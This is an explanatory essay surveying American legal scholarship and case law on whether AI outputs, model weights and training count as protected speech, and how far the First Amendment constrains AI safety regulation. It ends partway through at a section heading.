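# How far the First Amendment limits AI safety regulation: the disagreement among legal scholars

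## What is the dispute about, and which free speech rules does it turn on?

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts hold the states to the same rule. AI safety regulation aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm by setting rules for how companies train, test, release and report on them. Since 2023, American legal scholars have disagreed about how far the First Amendment limits such regulation. Chatbots and image generators produce text and pictures that look like speech, but it is unsettled whether the law treats them as anyone's speech. The answer affects how much a government must prove when a company sues to block a safety rule. It also matters for a bill that members of Congress introduced in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human performance in most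 or all cognitive domains.

A legislature might plausibly bar companies from releasing any AI model that can help a layperson make a biological weapon. To enforce that rule, someone has to run the model, ask it about pathogens and read the answers. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, thinks any effective safety law has to work roughly like this, because nobody can look inside a trained model and tell what it will write. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In his version, evaluators test the model, and the legal consequences depend on what they find. The owner of a model that regularly gives very dangerous answers can't release it or has to destroy it, while occasional, mildly dangerous answers might only require the owner to pay for each one. This approach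 treats the rule as product safety regulation, and Salib compares it to emissions standards for cars, which push manufacturers to invest in cleaner engines without telling them which engine to build.

The same rule looks like censorship, though, if one starts from the text that the evaluators read. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of an online magazine on law and security, made this argument in Lawfare's *A Machine With First Amendment Rights* (2023). He reasoned that large language models produce expression, which doesn't have to be original to have constitutional protection. In his view, companies that run the models, such as OpenAI, have speech rights just as the New York Times Company does. A company may suppress its own model's output whenever it likes, but the government may do so only under a few exceptions, such as defamation and incitement. On this reasoning, an official who keeps a model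 off the market because of what it writes about viruses is doing something close to stopping a newspaper from publishing. Wittes himself thought that the result "cannot be right", but he saw no way to avoid it without a change in the doctrine.

The dispute is hard because both descriptions fit the rule. The evaluators read text and judge it by its subject, but they do so to prevent an epidemic, not because of anyone's opinions about viruses.

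### What a safety law can touch

"Regulating AI" can mean restricting several quite different things, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for another.

Source code is a program in the form that people write and read. An AI system's source code includes the instructions that set up the network, feed it data and run the finished model. A safety law could forbid a researcher from publishing this code.

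Model weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The model converts the question into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers using the weights, and converts the result back into words. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, already had more than a hundred billion weights, and a person who opened the file containing them would see only a list of numbers. A safety law could forbid a company from posting its model's weights for anyone to download.

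Training is the process that sets the weights. For a language model, software starts with random weights, has the model predict the next word in a passage, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over a vast body of text. Salib cites an estimate that the text used for GPT-3 was equivalent to about ninety million novels. Developers then usually have people rate the model's answers and train it further to make answers like the better-rated ones more likely. A law could require developers to get a licence before they begin a very large training run.

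Outputs are whatever the finished system produces, such as text, images, sound, code, or commands that move a robot or change a bank balance. The bioweapon rule keeps a model off the market based on its outputs. Finally, a law can leave the system alone and compel the company to speak, for instance by requiring it to publish its safety plan.

Salib uses "code" to mean a model's weights, as he explains in a footnote, while the older court cases about code concern programs that people wrote. The difference could matter a good deal for a ban on releasing a model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights, so courts could treat the ban differently for different files.

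### Coverage, and what a law singles out

Lawyers separate the question of whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all (coverage) from whether, once it applies, the government loses (protection). A driver with a speeding ticket has no First Amendment argument, because driving fast isn't covered. A brass band marching through a suburb at two in the morning is covered, but the town can probably still stop it. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, includes a ban on noisy night parades among the rules that courts might well uphold. So someone can believe that AI outputs are speech and that the government may restrict many of them.

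Salib describes the First Amendment's scope a little differently. He puts the speech of people with constitutional rights at the core, surrounded by things that are merely useful for speaking, such as listening, loudspeakers, radio waves and theatres. In his view, laws aimed at these things still get some First Amendment review, but it is less strict. So although Salib denies that AI outputs are anyone's protected speech, he doesn't place them wholly outside the amendment.

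When a law restricts covered speech, courts ask whether it singles out a viewpoint, a subject, or neither. A viewpoint-based law favours one side, like a town rule that lets people hand out leaflets for the mayor but not against her. A content-based law restricts a subject without favouring a side; Sunstein's example is a statute against discussing fishing online. A content-neutral law does neither, like a ban on all picketing near a grammar school during class hours. Sunstein writes that a law against AI systems criticising the president would be viewpoint-based and almost certainly void, while a law barring them from discussing foreign policy at all would be content-based and presumptively void. His examples of content-neutral rules include a flat ban on certain kinds of AI, and a pause.

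The bioweapon rule fits easily in Sunstein's content-neutral group if it is described as a ban on a kind of model. It looks content-based if it is described by how evaluators apply it, because they have to read a model's outputs to tell forbidden instructions for a toxin from permitted instructions for bubble bath. Salib concedes this, on the assumption that outputs are protected speech. Sunstein meets a similar puzzle with deep fakes, the realistic fake recordings that AI can make of real people, because identifying one requires looking at its content. He would still treat a ban on them as content-neutral, because it depends on how someone made the recording and not on its message. That reasoning could easily extend to a rule triggered by the amount of computing power in a training run. It would be harder to apply to a rule triggered by what a model can explain about viruses, so a good deal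 may depend on how the rule is drafted.

### The three levels of scrutiny

The sorting matters because it usually determines which test the government has to pass. The Supreme Court stated all three tests in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

| Test | Where courts normally use it | What has to be true of the law | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws | It serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means | A town code with different size limits for political signs and signs pointing to a church service |
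| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws, and laws that burden speech only incidentally | It advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden "substantially more speech than necessary" | A volume limit at an outdoor concert |
| Rational basis review | Laws that restrict only unprotected speech, and ordinary regulation | Some "reasonably conceivable state of facts" would give it a rational basis | A hygiene rule for restaurant kitchens |

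*Paxton* shows how much the choice of test matters, because three courts applied three different tests to the same statute. Texas required websites to verify that their visitors were adults if more than a third of the material on the site was sexual and harmful to minors. The federal trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The appeals court applied rational basis review and lifted the block. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled for Texas by six votes to three. That test doesn't require a state to use the least restrictive means, so the law could stand even if a less restrictive alternative existed.

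Salib, relying on an empirical study of federal decisions, says that a non-trivial fraction of laws survive strict scrutiny. A year later, the Supreme Court said in *Paxton* that strict scrutiny works only if it is almost always fatal in practice. If lower courts follow that remark, a safety law subject to strict scrutiny is less likely to survive than Salib's article suggested.

He was already pessimistic about whether such regulation could survive strict scrutiny. He thinks a law limited to the most dangerous outputs, such as instructions for making the nerve agent VX, might survive. But users keep finding prompts that get around a model's safety training, so a sensible regulator would also want to act when a model explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, as a sign that worse answers are within reach. Covering those outputs makes the law more likely to fail strict scrutiny, because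 it then restricts speech that is much less dangerous than the speech the government is worried about.

### When an act counts as speech

Much of what a safety law forbids is an act, such as uploading a file or starting a training run. Acts can have First Amendment coverage too. In the Supreme Court's *Spence v. Washington* (1974), a man had hung an American flag upside down from his apartment window with a peace symbol taped to it, in protest at the recent American actions in Cambodia and the deaths at Kent State University. The state convicted him of improper use of the flag, and the Court reversed. It pointed to two facts, which have since become the Spence test for expressive conduct:

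- he intended to convey a particular message;
- in the circumstances, the people who saw the flag were very likely to understand it.

In *Texas v. Johnson*, the 1989 flag-burning case, the Supreme Court repeated the Spence test and cautioned that an "apparently limitless variety of conduct" does not become speech merely because the person doing it wants to express an idea. Filling a building with chips seems a weak candidate for coverage under that test, even if the owner does it to express a view about progress. Posting a model's weights online to protest secrecy is a stronger candidate.

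The caution comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the burning was expressive, and upheld his conviction all the same, since the government needed people to keep their cards for the draft to run smoothly. The O'Brien test has four parts, and a law that restricts conduct with an expressive side has to satisfy all of them:

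1. The government has the constitutional power to enact it.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
4. It restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

The Spence test determines whether the First Amendment covers an act, and the O'Brien test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, determines whether the government may restrict it anyway. For AI, the difficult part of O'Brien is probably the third requirement, that the government's interest be unrelated to suppressing expression. Preventing an epidemic plainly meets it, but a challenger would describe the interest as preventing people from learning how to start one, which is closer to suppressing ideas.

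Courts are inconsistent in how strictly they review laws that mainly regulate non-expressive conduct and burden speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny and sometimes something near rational basis review, according to *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, a 2025 Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

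A government that defends its rule as a regulation of conduct also has to deal with the Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy, treatment meant to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity, on minors. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, sued. SCOTUSblog reported in March 2026 that the justices ruled 8–1 that the ban discriminated against her for the views she expressed, and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny. The law also covered physical treatments, but that did not help the state. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conversion Therapy Bans, as Applied to Talk Therapy, Regulate Speech* (2026), a post on a blog by law professors, quotes the key passage, which says that a law on the content of speech does not escape searching review "just because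 it mostly regulates non-expressive conduct". The Court's example was *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which the state prosecuted a man for disturbing the peace after he wore a jacket with a vulgar anti-draft message in a courthouse. After *Chiles*, if a safety law restricts some speech for its content, calling the law "product regulation" won't be enough to save it, though the decision does not make a model a speaker.

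### Permission, compulsion and unprotected speech

Courts also distrust prior restraints, which restrict speech before it is published. A mayor who makes the local paper submit each issue for approval has imposed one, even if she approves every issue. Sunstein, citing an earlier Supreme Court decision, explains that courts distrust such rules because they suppress communication before anyone has properly determined that it lacks First Amendment protection. Many AI safety proposals raise this concern because they aim to stop a dangerous model before it reaches the public.

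Mark and Scher, who work for two organisations concerned with AI risk, base their approval scheme on the federal agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors. Although the scheme regulates AI models as products that must be shown to be safe, they also analyse it as a prior restraint in case a court decides that models are speech. They expect courts to uphold it as an "administrative" prior restraint if developers have enough procedural safeguards. They are much less confident about a scheme to classify AI research as secret. They call this a "classic" prior restraint, which is presumptively unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

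The First Amendment also limits when the government can make someone speak, which is known as compelled speech. In the standard example, *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a state could not order schoolchildren to salute the flag. Courts are far more willing to let the government require plain facts on a label, such as the ingredients of a packaged food. A duty to publish a safety plan could resemble either, depending on whether the company has to report facts or take positions on contested risks.

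The First Amendment does not protect some kinds of speech. The list in *Paxton* includes obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct, and a law that restricts only these needs only a rational basis. Sunstein argues that speech that is unprotected when it comes from a person is also unprotected when it comes from a machine. He gives the example of false advertising. In April 2023 he asked ChatGPT for an advertisement claiming that aspirin prevents cancer, and it wrote one with invented testimonials. The government could forbid a seller to run that advertisement, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

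Instructions for making a pathogen are not their own category of unprotected speech, so a government would have to fit them into an existing one. The obvious choice is incitement, but *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) limits that category to speech that aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. That test suits a speaker urging a crowd to violence better than an AI model's answer to a chemistry question.

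### How the debate began

Scholars were applying these rules to computers well before ChatGPT. In 2013 Stuart Minor Benjamin argued in *Algorithms and Speech* that search results express the judgment of the people who designed the ranking, while Wu (2013), in *Machine Speech*, maintained that courts tend not to protect businesses that handle information in a functional way, such as couriers and telephone companies. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton (2016), in *Siri-ously?*, found that existing law did not rule out speech rights for a sufficiently complex AI itself. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, attributed a bot's words to its human creator, however loose the link between the two. Lessig (2021), in *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants*, feared that applying ordinary doctrine unthinkingly would protect machine speech, and argued that the First Amendment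 should not cover machines with a sufficiently sophisticated grasp of language. When these papers were written, the systems in use were search engines, voice assistants and simple bots. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 made the question more urgent. Wittes wrote his article in March 2023, the day after hearing Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, tell a conference that any regulation of content runs into First Amendment problems. Four days after it appeared, Rozenshtein (2023), in *ChatGPT and the First Amendment*, replied by asking whose rights were at stake, and pointed to the people who use the systems, both as speakers and as listeners. Sunstein had a draft of his paper by the end of April.

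Scholars take three broad positions. The broad-protection position is that AI outputs are protected speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson gave an early version of it in 2023, and some scholars extend the protection to weights and training choices. The no-speech position, which Salib defends, is that outputs are not the protected speech of any person. The functional position, which has roots in Wu's article, is that the law may regulate models for what they do, as it regulates other machines. Not every scholar fits one position. Mark and Scher, for example, would protect algorithms and the text that people use a model to write, but not the weights.

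## Why do some scholars hold that AI outputs are protected speech?

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, are "inclined to say yes" to protecting AI output as speech, because of the people who create and use the programs. They accept that current AI programs aren't people, have no constitutional rights and, as far as anyone can tell, have no self to express. But the company that builds a program, the people who read its output, and readers who use it in their own writing could each have a First Amendment claim. These claims rest on different cases and would protect different amounts of output.

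### The company's right to speak

The Supreme Court held in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), and again in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), that speech doesn't lose protection just because the speaker is a corporation. Volokh and colleagues build on these rulings to argue that an AI program's output is indirectly the company's attempt to give reliable answers, much as a newspaper is its publisher's attempt to give reliable news. They don't see why it should matter that the company does this by picking training data and having people rate the model's answers, rather than by hiring reporters and setting newsroom procedures.

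They aren't very confident in this argument, which they say "may prove too much". A corporation also affects its speech when it fires an employee or saves money it could spend on speaking, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect all of that. Also, nobody at the company wrote the chatbot's answers, and often nobody there has seen them. They cite Dan Burk, who compares AI text to patterns in clouds, where people can find meaning nobody put there. Unlike clouds, though, models are designed to produce readable text. If a few people carefully train a model to express their own views, its output may well be a conduit for those views.

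Protection on this basis would therefore depend on how closely people had shaped an answer, which a court would have to decide case by case. Answers from a model that a campaign group had tuned to argue its cause would probably get a good deal of protection, while a strange answer that nobody at a large AI company foresaw might get none.

Four Supreme Court justices have since raised similar doubts. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, quotes them asking, in a case about social media, whether a decision that a company leaves to an AI tool is still a human's expressive choice. He still thinks AI companies have a claim to the rights of a publisher. Whether training a model is a kind of editing is a separate dispute, and Volokh and colleagues suggest courts may not need to resolve it, because users' rights could be enough to protect the outputs.

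### The reader's right to receive information

The argument these scholars call the strongest is based on the reader's rights, so it doesn't require a speaker who has rights. One of its main cases is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, without having to return the postcard. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it limited the addressee's First Amendment rights. The Court didn't rely on the sender's rights. Justice Brennan wrote separately that Americans had a right to receive a foreign government's propaganda, even though it wasn't clear whether the amendment protected the propaganda itself.

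In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing obscene films in his home, even though obscenity is unprotected speech. The Court said that the Constitution protects "the right to receive information and ideas".

*Stanley* is less useful for AI than that phrase suggests, because the Court also relied on the privacy of the home. Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at TechFreedom, an advocacy group that describes itself as a nonpartisan technology policy think tank, admits this in a footnote to *AI + 1A* (2026). He replies that people should be free to use a language model at home too. But a right to read something at home doesn't obviously include a right to have a company supply it, and most AI laws regulate the supplier.

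Barthold tries to close the gap with *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made booksellers liable for any obscene book in their shops, even if they didn't know what was in it. The Court struck it down because booksellers who had to vouch for every book would stock fewer of them, leaving the public less to read. Barthold infers that the government can't get around readers' rights by regulating a model at its source. The case supports him against vague or sweeping duties that would make a company suppress harmless answers too, but it seems to offer less support against a rule aimed at a narrow class of dangerous answers.

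Volokh and colleagues add other kinds of speech that courts have protected largely for the audience's sake. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on pharmacists advertising prescription drug prices, partly because of consumers' interest in the information. Courts have also said that dead people have no constitutional rights, yet Americans surely have a First Amendment interest in reading Machiavelli. Volokh and colleagues conclude that a communication can be valuable to its reader whether a foreign government, a dead author or an AI program wrote it.

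A person wrote the message in all of these examples, though, so they apply to AI only by analogy. Barthold concedes this about *Lamont*. Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik, two scholars who think most AI output is unprotected, would limit the right to hear to communications that humans generate. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a 2025 paper on model licensing, calls the listener argument perhaps the most compelling one for protecting outputs, but it compares an output to the crash of a tree falling in a forest, which isn't speech even if somebody hears it.

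Volokh and colleagues reply that the right to hear rests on the communication's value to the listener. Their reply seems persuasive for an essay on abortion, because a reader can test the essay's reasoning without knowing where it came from. The reply less clearly answers the objection about the tree, that a text with no author may not be "speech" at all. Salib rejects protection on similar grounds, arguing that no one communicates through an AI output.

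Lessig raised a different objection, based on *Bluman v. FEC*, a 2011 decision upholding a ban on campaign contributions and spending by certain foreigners. American voters might have wanted to hear from those foreigners, so he took the case to show that political speech isn't always protected just because people want to hear it. Volokh and colleagues answer that *Bluman* rests on special rules about foreigners taking part in government, including elections, and doesn't weaken *Lamont*.

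If the listener argument works, it would protect almost anything that a person wants to read. Volokh and colleagues give the example of state laws restricting AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion, gender identity or climate change. They see little reason to give outputs the weaker protection that advertisements get. The Supreme Court justified that weaker protection on the grounds that advertisers can more easily check their claims and that the profit motive will keep them advertising despite regulation. Volokh and colleagues doubt that either reason applies to most AI output, and charging for access to a model doesn't turn its answers into advertisements.

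### The user's right to speak with a tool

People also use AI to produce their own speech, for example by asking it for a draft to edit and publish or for background research before they write. Several federal appeals courts have held that people may film police officers in public, as in *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011). A camera isn't a person, and someone filming an arrest isn't yet saying anything, but courts protect the filming because it lets the person show others what happened. Volokh and colleagues think the same reasoning covers an AI program, since the user decides what prompt to give just as the person filming decides what to record.

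These scholars describe protection for AI outputs as one case of a broader rule that the First Amendment protects technologies that help people speak. The amendment mentions "the press", which they read as a reference to the printing press, and the Supreme Court has since extended protection to film, cable television and the internet.

This argument is narrower than the one about listeners because it depends on the user having something to say. A person who asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg isn't preparing a speech. But the argument applies to the tool as well as to particular sentences, so it could matter more for a law that removes a model altogether. Barthold gives the example of Minnesota's special tax on paper and ink used in bulk, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983 although the state argued that it was only regulating materials. An AI company could cite that decision against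 limits on building or using models. The government would answer that newsprint has few uses besides publishing, whereas people also use AI models to control equipment and run software.

### Protection that depends on who is affected

Sunstein reaches a similar result by asking whose rights a law would violate. He thinks AI itself has no First Amendment rights. Even animals that communicate lack them, and he mentions a 1983 appeals court decision that dismissed a talking cat's claims in a footnote. But books and films don't have rights either, and the law still protects the people who make and enjoy them. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly distinguishes rights that belong to a being for its own sake from derivative rights, such as a corporation's, which exist to protect people.

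Sunstein gives the example of a law that stops AI systems from criticising the president. He finds it "abhorrent" to think that the government could do this, and considers three reasons why it couldn't. The first is that the First Amendment forbids viewpoint discrimination whoever is affected. He rejects this because, in his view, there is no violation unless somebody's rights are infringed. The second is that the law violates the rights of the people who make or use the AI. He accepts this in many cases, but is less sure about AI that acts independently. If the government silences Frankenstein's monster, Dr Frankenstein probably can't complain that it has silenced him. The third is that people want to hear what the AI says.

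Sunstein's main authority for this is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, but the Attorney General refused to let him into the United States. Mandel had no First Amendment right to enter. The Supreme Court agreed that the professors' rights were at stake, but it ruled for the government. It reasoned that the power to exclude foreigners is part of national sovereignty and that officials had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. Sunstein treats this outcome as specific to immigration, and he reads the case as establishing that the government must justify any restriction on speech that people want to hear, even if the speaker has no rights.

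Barthold is generally bolder than Sunstein, but he calls *Kleindienst* "a wash" and leaves it out of his list of supporting cases. His caution seems right, because the professors lost under a test that was very lenient to the government. The case is therefore stronger evidence that courts consider listeners' interests than that they give those interests much weight.

Sunstein recognises that his reasoning also has some odd consequences. He accepts that it would also be unconstitutional for a law to require favourable answers about the president from a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a stock answer when someone shakes it.

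Sunstein doesn't rule out that a more humanlike AI could one day have rights, and he isn't sure whom a court should hold responsible when an AI acts on its own. In the body of the article, he says that a ban on criticism of the president would be plainly unconstitutional, but in the abstract he calls it an "unanswered question" whether the First Amendment gives any protection to people who want to read something from an AI. He ends by saying that the law can stop an AI that is operating on its own. That would be a large concession to safety regulators, but he says it in a passage about unprotected speech and may mean it to apply only there.

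### Why these authors want courts to protect readers

Sunstein's worry about a government that could regulate outputs however it liked has a real example. In April 2023, reporters described draft rules for generative AI from China's internet regulator that would have required companies to reflect "socialist core values" and forbidden them to make negative statements about the nation's leaders or offer prohibited accounts of history. Sunstein thought nothing of the sort was imaginable in the United States, but the First Amendment wouldn't prevent such rules if it didn't cover outputs at all.

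Barthold's American example is the executive order on "woke AI" that the Trump administration issued in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to use language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and don't favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. It cites Google's image generator, which produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. Barthold admits that the order may be constitutional, since it applies only to systems that the government uses, and a government can choose its own messages. He asks readers to imagine the same order applied to every model. The order is evidence that American officials care about the political slant of AI outputs, but it isn't yet the kind of censorship that he fears.

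Another reason for protection is that adults should decide for themselves what to believe. Barthold quotes Justice Jackson, who wrote in 1945 that "every person must be his own watchman for truth". Volokh and colleagues put more weight on democracy and the search for truth. Voters need to hear and compare arguments, and a growing number get their information from AI. Barthold cites a 2025 poll in which 60 per cent of Americans, and 74 per cent of those under 30, said they used AI to find information.

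These reasons are strongest when a chatbot discusses the president or climate change. They seem weaker for a laboratory protocol that would help someone make a toxin, because few citizens need one to vote or form opinions. But they still apply, because a government free to decide which scientific answers are dangerous could suppress inconvenient facts.

### Wider claims

Barthold goes further than the professors. He combines the reader's right to information with the developer's right to make editorial choices, and treats outputs as fully protected speech. In his view, an output is protected if a human made some choice along the way and the end product is expressive. He also rejects the argument that a chatbot is simply a product subject to safety regulation, arguing that a book is a product too, and the state still can't ban it because its message is upsetting.

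He therefore expects most current proposals to regulate chatbots to face strict scrutiny and fail it. One is a New York bill that would stop chatbots from giving advice that amounts to practising law or medicine without a licence. The Supreme Court's decision for the talk therapist in *Chiles v. Salazar*, which came after his paper, probably supports his view, though the speaker in that case was human.

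Barthold's paper is an advocate's brief, with separate appeals to conservative and liberal readers, and he presents the law as more settled than it is, calling his two doctrines "rock-solid". His survey of the right to information covers eight cases, none of which involved text composed by a machine. One is *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), about a school board that removed books from its libraries. He acknowledges that only four justices supported the opinion he quotes.

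In *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, Evelyn Aswad (2026) argues that the global standard for freedom of expression, which is separate from the First Amendment, protects people's right to seek and receive information of any kind, including AI outputs. She argues that it also protects people who share those outputs as part of their own speech. The main source of that standard is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects a right to "seek, receive and impart information" through any medium, as Tech Policy Press' *In Geneva the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* explains.

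The standard Aswad relies on explicitly mentions receiving information, so its wording fits AI users more easily than the First Amendment's does. Her argument doesn't show that an American court would strike down an AI law under the Constitution. She expects the standard to affect debates about regulation around the world and argues that companies providing general-purpose AI should respect freedom of expression too. She accepts that governments may restrict outputs if they follow the standard's safeguards.

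### What they concede

None of these authors thinks that First Amendment protection would free AI companies from all liability. Volokh discusses defamation in the most detail. Suppose a search engine's AI summary falsely tells an employer that a job applicant is an embezzler. The applicant could sue even if the employer was the only reader, and a general warning that the program makes mistakes wouldn't shield the company from liability, just as a front-page warning wouldn't shield a newspaper.

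A public figure who sues over a false statement by an AI program has to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. That is difficult if the program invented the statement and nobody at the company had heard of it. But once the person complains, the company knows, and a court might well hold it liable if it fails to take reasonable steps and the program repeats the falsehood. Private individuals can sometimes win by proving negligence, for example by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the error.

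Volokh is less certain about false information that leads to physical injury. The publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia defeated a lawsuit over its allegedly misleading descriptions of deadly species, partly on First Amendment grounds, but the court did not rule out claims of deliberate misrepresentation. Volokh thinks an AI company might likewise be liable if it is told of a specific error and does nothing. He also thinks that pornographic deepfakes of people who haven't consented may well be unprotected. He calls it a difficult and unresolved question whether the First Amendment protects accurate information that helps people commit crimes, such as bomb-making instructions.

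Sunstein also concedes that unprotected speech stays unprotected when a machine produces it, but he adds that a law relying on this point would have to be specific. A statute that simply forbade AI to produce "speech that is unprotected by the First Amendment" might be void for vagueness, because free speech doctrine is too complicated for people to know what the statute prohibits.

He also accepts content-neutral rules that pass intermediate scrutiny, which he says requires leaving people ample other ways to communicate. A public university could certainly forbid students to use language models in exams. A law that let people use AI only between 9:00 and 9:15 p.m. would also be content-neutral, but he expects courts to strike it down.

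These scholars disagree about whether the government may compel disclosure. Volokh and colleagues think some disclosure requirements may be constitutional, because more information can serve the listeners whose interests justify protecting AI outputs. Barthold would apply strict scrutiny to a rule that makes a chatbot tell minors it isn't human. He doubts that a rule requiring this reminder every hour would pass even a more lenient test.

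### Content law and safety law

These authors worry mostly about laws on what a chatbot may tell people, but much of safety law is about other things. Barthold says that the state can regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, so he would presumably have no First Amendment objection to a rule requiring a company to protect its model's weights from theft.

In the Hoover Institution podcast *AI And Free Speech*, Volokh distinguishes speaking from acting. If an AI drives a car and causes harm, he says, other areas of law will govern it. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI agent that transfers money or attacks a computer network, although its commands are also a kind of text.

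Their arguments have less clear implications for the bioweapon rule, which evaluators would apply by reading a model's answers. Under the listener argument, people who want those answers have a First Amendment interest in them, so the rule is subject to the ordinary First Amendment tests. Volokh claims no more than that, and nothing he concedes contradicts Salib's fear that the best safety laws would struggle under strict scrutiny.

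A rule that bans a class of models regardless of their answers would be easier to defend, at least on Sunstein's account, because he gives a flat ban on certain kinds of AI as an example of a content-neutral rule. He doesn't say whether any particular ban would survive. Barthold discusses a superhuman AI that wants to harm people only in a footnote, where he calls the possibility too speculative to know what to do with. He compares it to the fear that a Bond villain might secretly take over every major newspaper, and argues that giving the government more power would make the danger worse. This is a policy argument, and it doesn't settle whether the First Amendment would permit a law against building such a system.

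## Why do others hold that AI outputs are nobody's speech?

Volokh and colleagues think courts can protect AI outputs without settling who is speaking. Salib thinks nobody with constitutional rights is speaking, because an output either isn't speech at all or is the speech of something that has no First Amendment rights. He argues that this changes the test a safety law has to pass. He openly wants safety laws to survive in court, and in the article he thanks the Center for AI Safety, which he advises, for comments and support.

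He reaches this conclusion by rejecting each possible speaker: the people who made the model, the person using it, the AI itself and the company that owns it.

### The developer and the user

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas, as books and films do. Salib accepts this and gives the example of *Papers, Please*, in which the player checks passports for a totalitarian state. Its maker had something to say about the banality of evil and could make the whole game fit that message. Even if software generates some of the encounters at random, they must take place in the game's fictional country and can't suggest that totalitarian rule is wise. A bot that reposts tweets praising Donald Trump also speaks for its owner, unlike one that reposts tweets at random.

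The makers of a large language model want a system that can discuss anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, although probably nobody at OpenAI knows or cares about them. Claude, Anthropic's model, may name Paul as its favourite Beatle even if everyone who built it prefers George, and nobody would call that a malfunction. When an output does match what the developer thinks, Salib compares it to a stopped watch, which isn't telling the time even when it is right twice a day.

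Salib also thinks a developer who wanted to speak through a model would find it very hard. A model must train on a vast amount of text to write coherently, so it starts out able to say almost anything, and later training adjusts only general features such as its values or style. If a Buddhist trained a model to hold Buddhist values, it would still discuss the weather and the history of the Yucatan. Salib compares this training to raising a kind child. If the child says she loves Aunt Jennifer, nobody takes this as her mother's declaration of love, and her mother may not even like Jennifer.

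This argument is persuasive for the rootworm answer but less so for the case Volokh and colleagues had in mind, where a few people carefully train a model to express their own views. Salib replies that this would be a strange and expensive way to deliver a message, since a simple chatbot could do it better. That is a reason to expect few such models, but it doesn't show that a court should deny them protection. Salib allows that fine-tuning a model might be expressive even if the outputs aren't the developer's speech.

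Salib thinks the user's claim fails for similar reasons. Suppose Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem mentions cream, which isn't in the traditional recipe. The mistake is Betty's, because the poem is hers. Even if Amber had asked for an "evocative, sensuous" haiku, she could have gotten the same poem. The U.S. Copyright Office used nearly the same reasoning in 2023, when it considered whether people can copyright what an AI generates for them.

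Salib makes an exception for a user who tells a model to repeat her words exactly, because the model is then working as her scribe. He suggests that safety rules could exempt this use with little added risk, since the user already has the text.

### The AI and the company

Massaro and Norton suggested that a sufficiently complex AI might have speech rights because it could contribute to democratic culture and the search for truth. Salib answers that foreigners abroad, such as Belgians in Belgium, already do both and still have no First Amendment rights. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court called it long settled that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. Courts have also refused constitutional claims on behalf of orcas and elephants. Extending rights to AI would raise questions that no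 earlier extension has raised, such as whether every copy of an AI would get a vote if AIs could vote, and whether an identical copy could bring the same lawsuit again after the first one lost.

On this view, if an output isn't any person's speech, a company can't turn it into protected speech by owning the model. The Supreme Court protected corporate speech in *Citizens United* because a corporation is an association of citizens. Salib gives the example of a group of pastors who write an appeal for civil rights and form a newspaper company to print it. If the company had no First Amendment defence, a defamation suit could silence the pastors by taking its presses. But the company's rights come only from the pastors. In the 2020 case, the foreign affiliates of an American organisation had no First Amendment rights because the people in them had none.

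The argument about companies depends on the arguments before it. If a court decides that some outputs express the views of the people who trained the model, the company can also claim those outputs as its speech.

### The right to hear a speaker who has no rights

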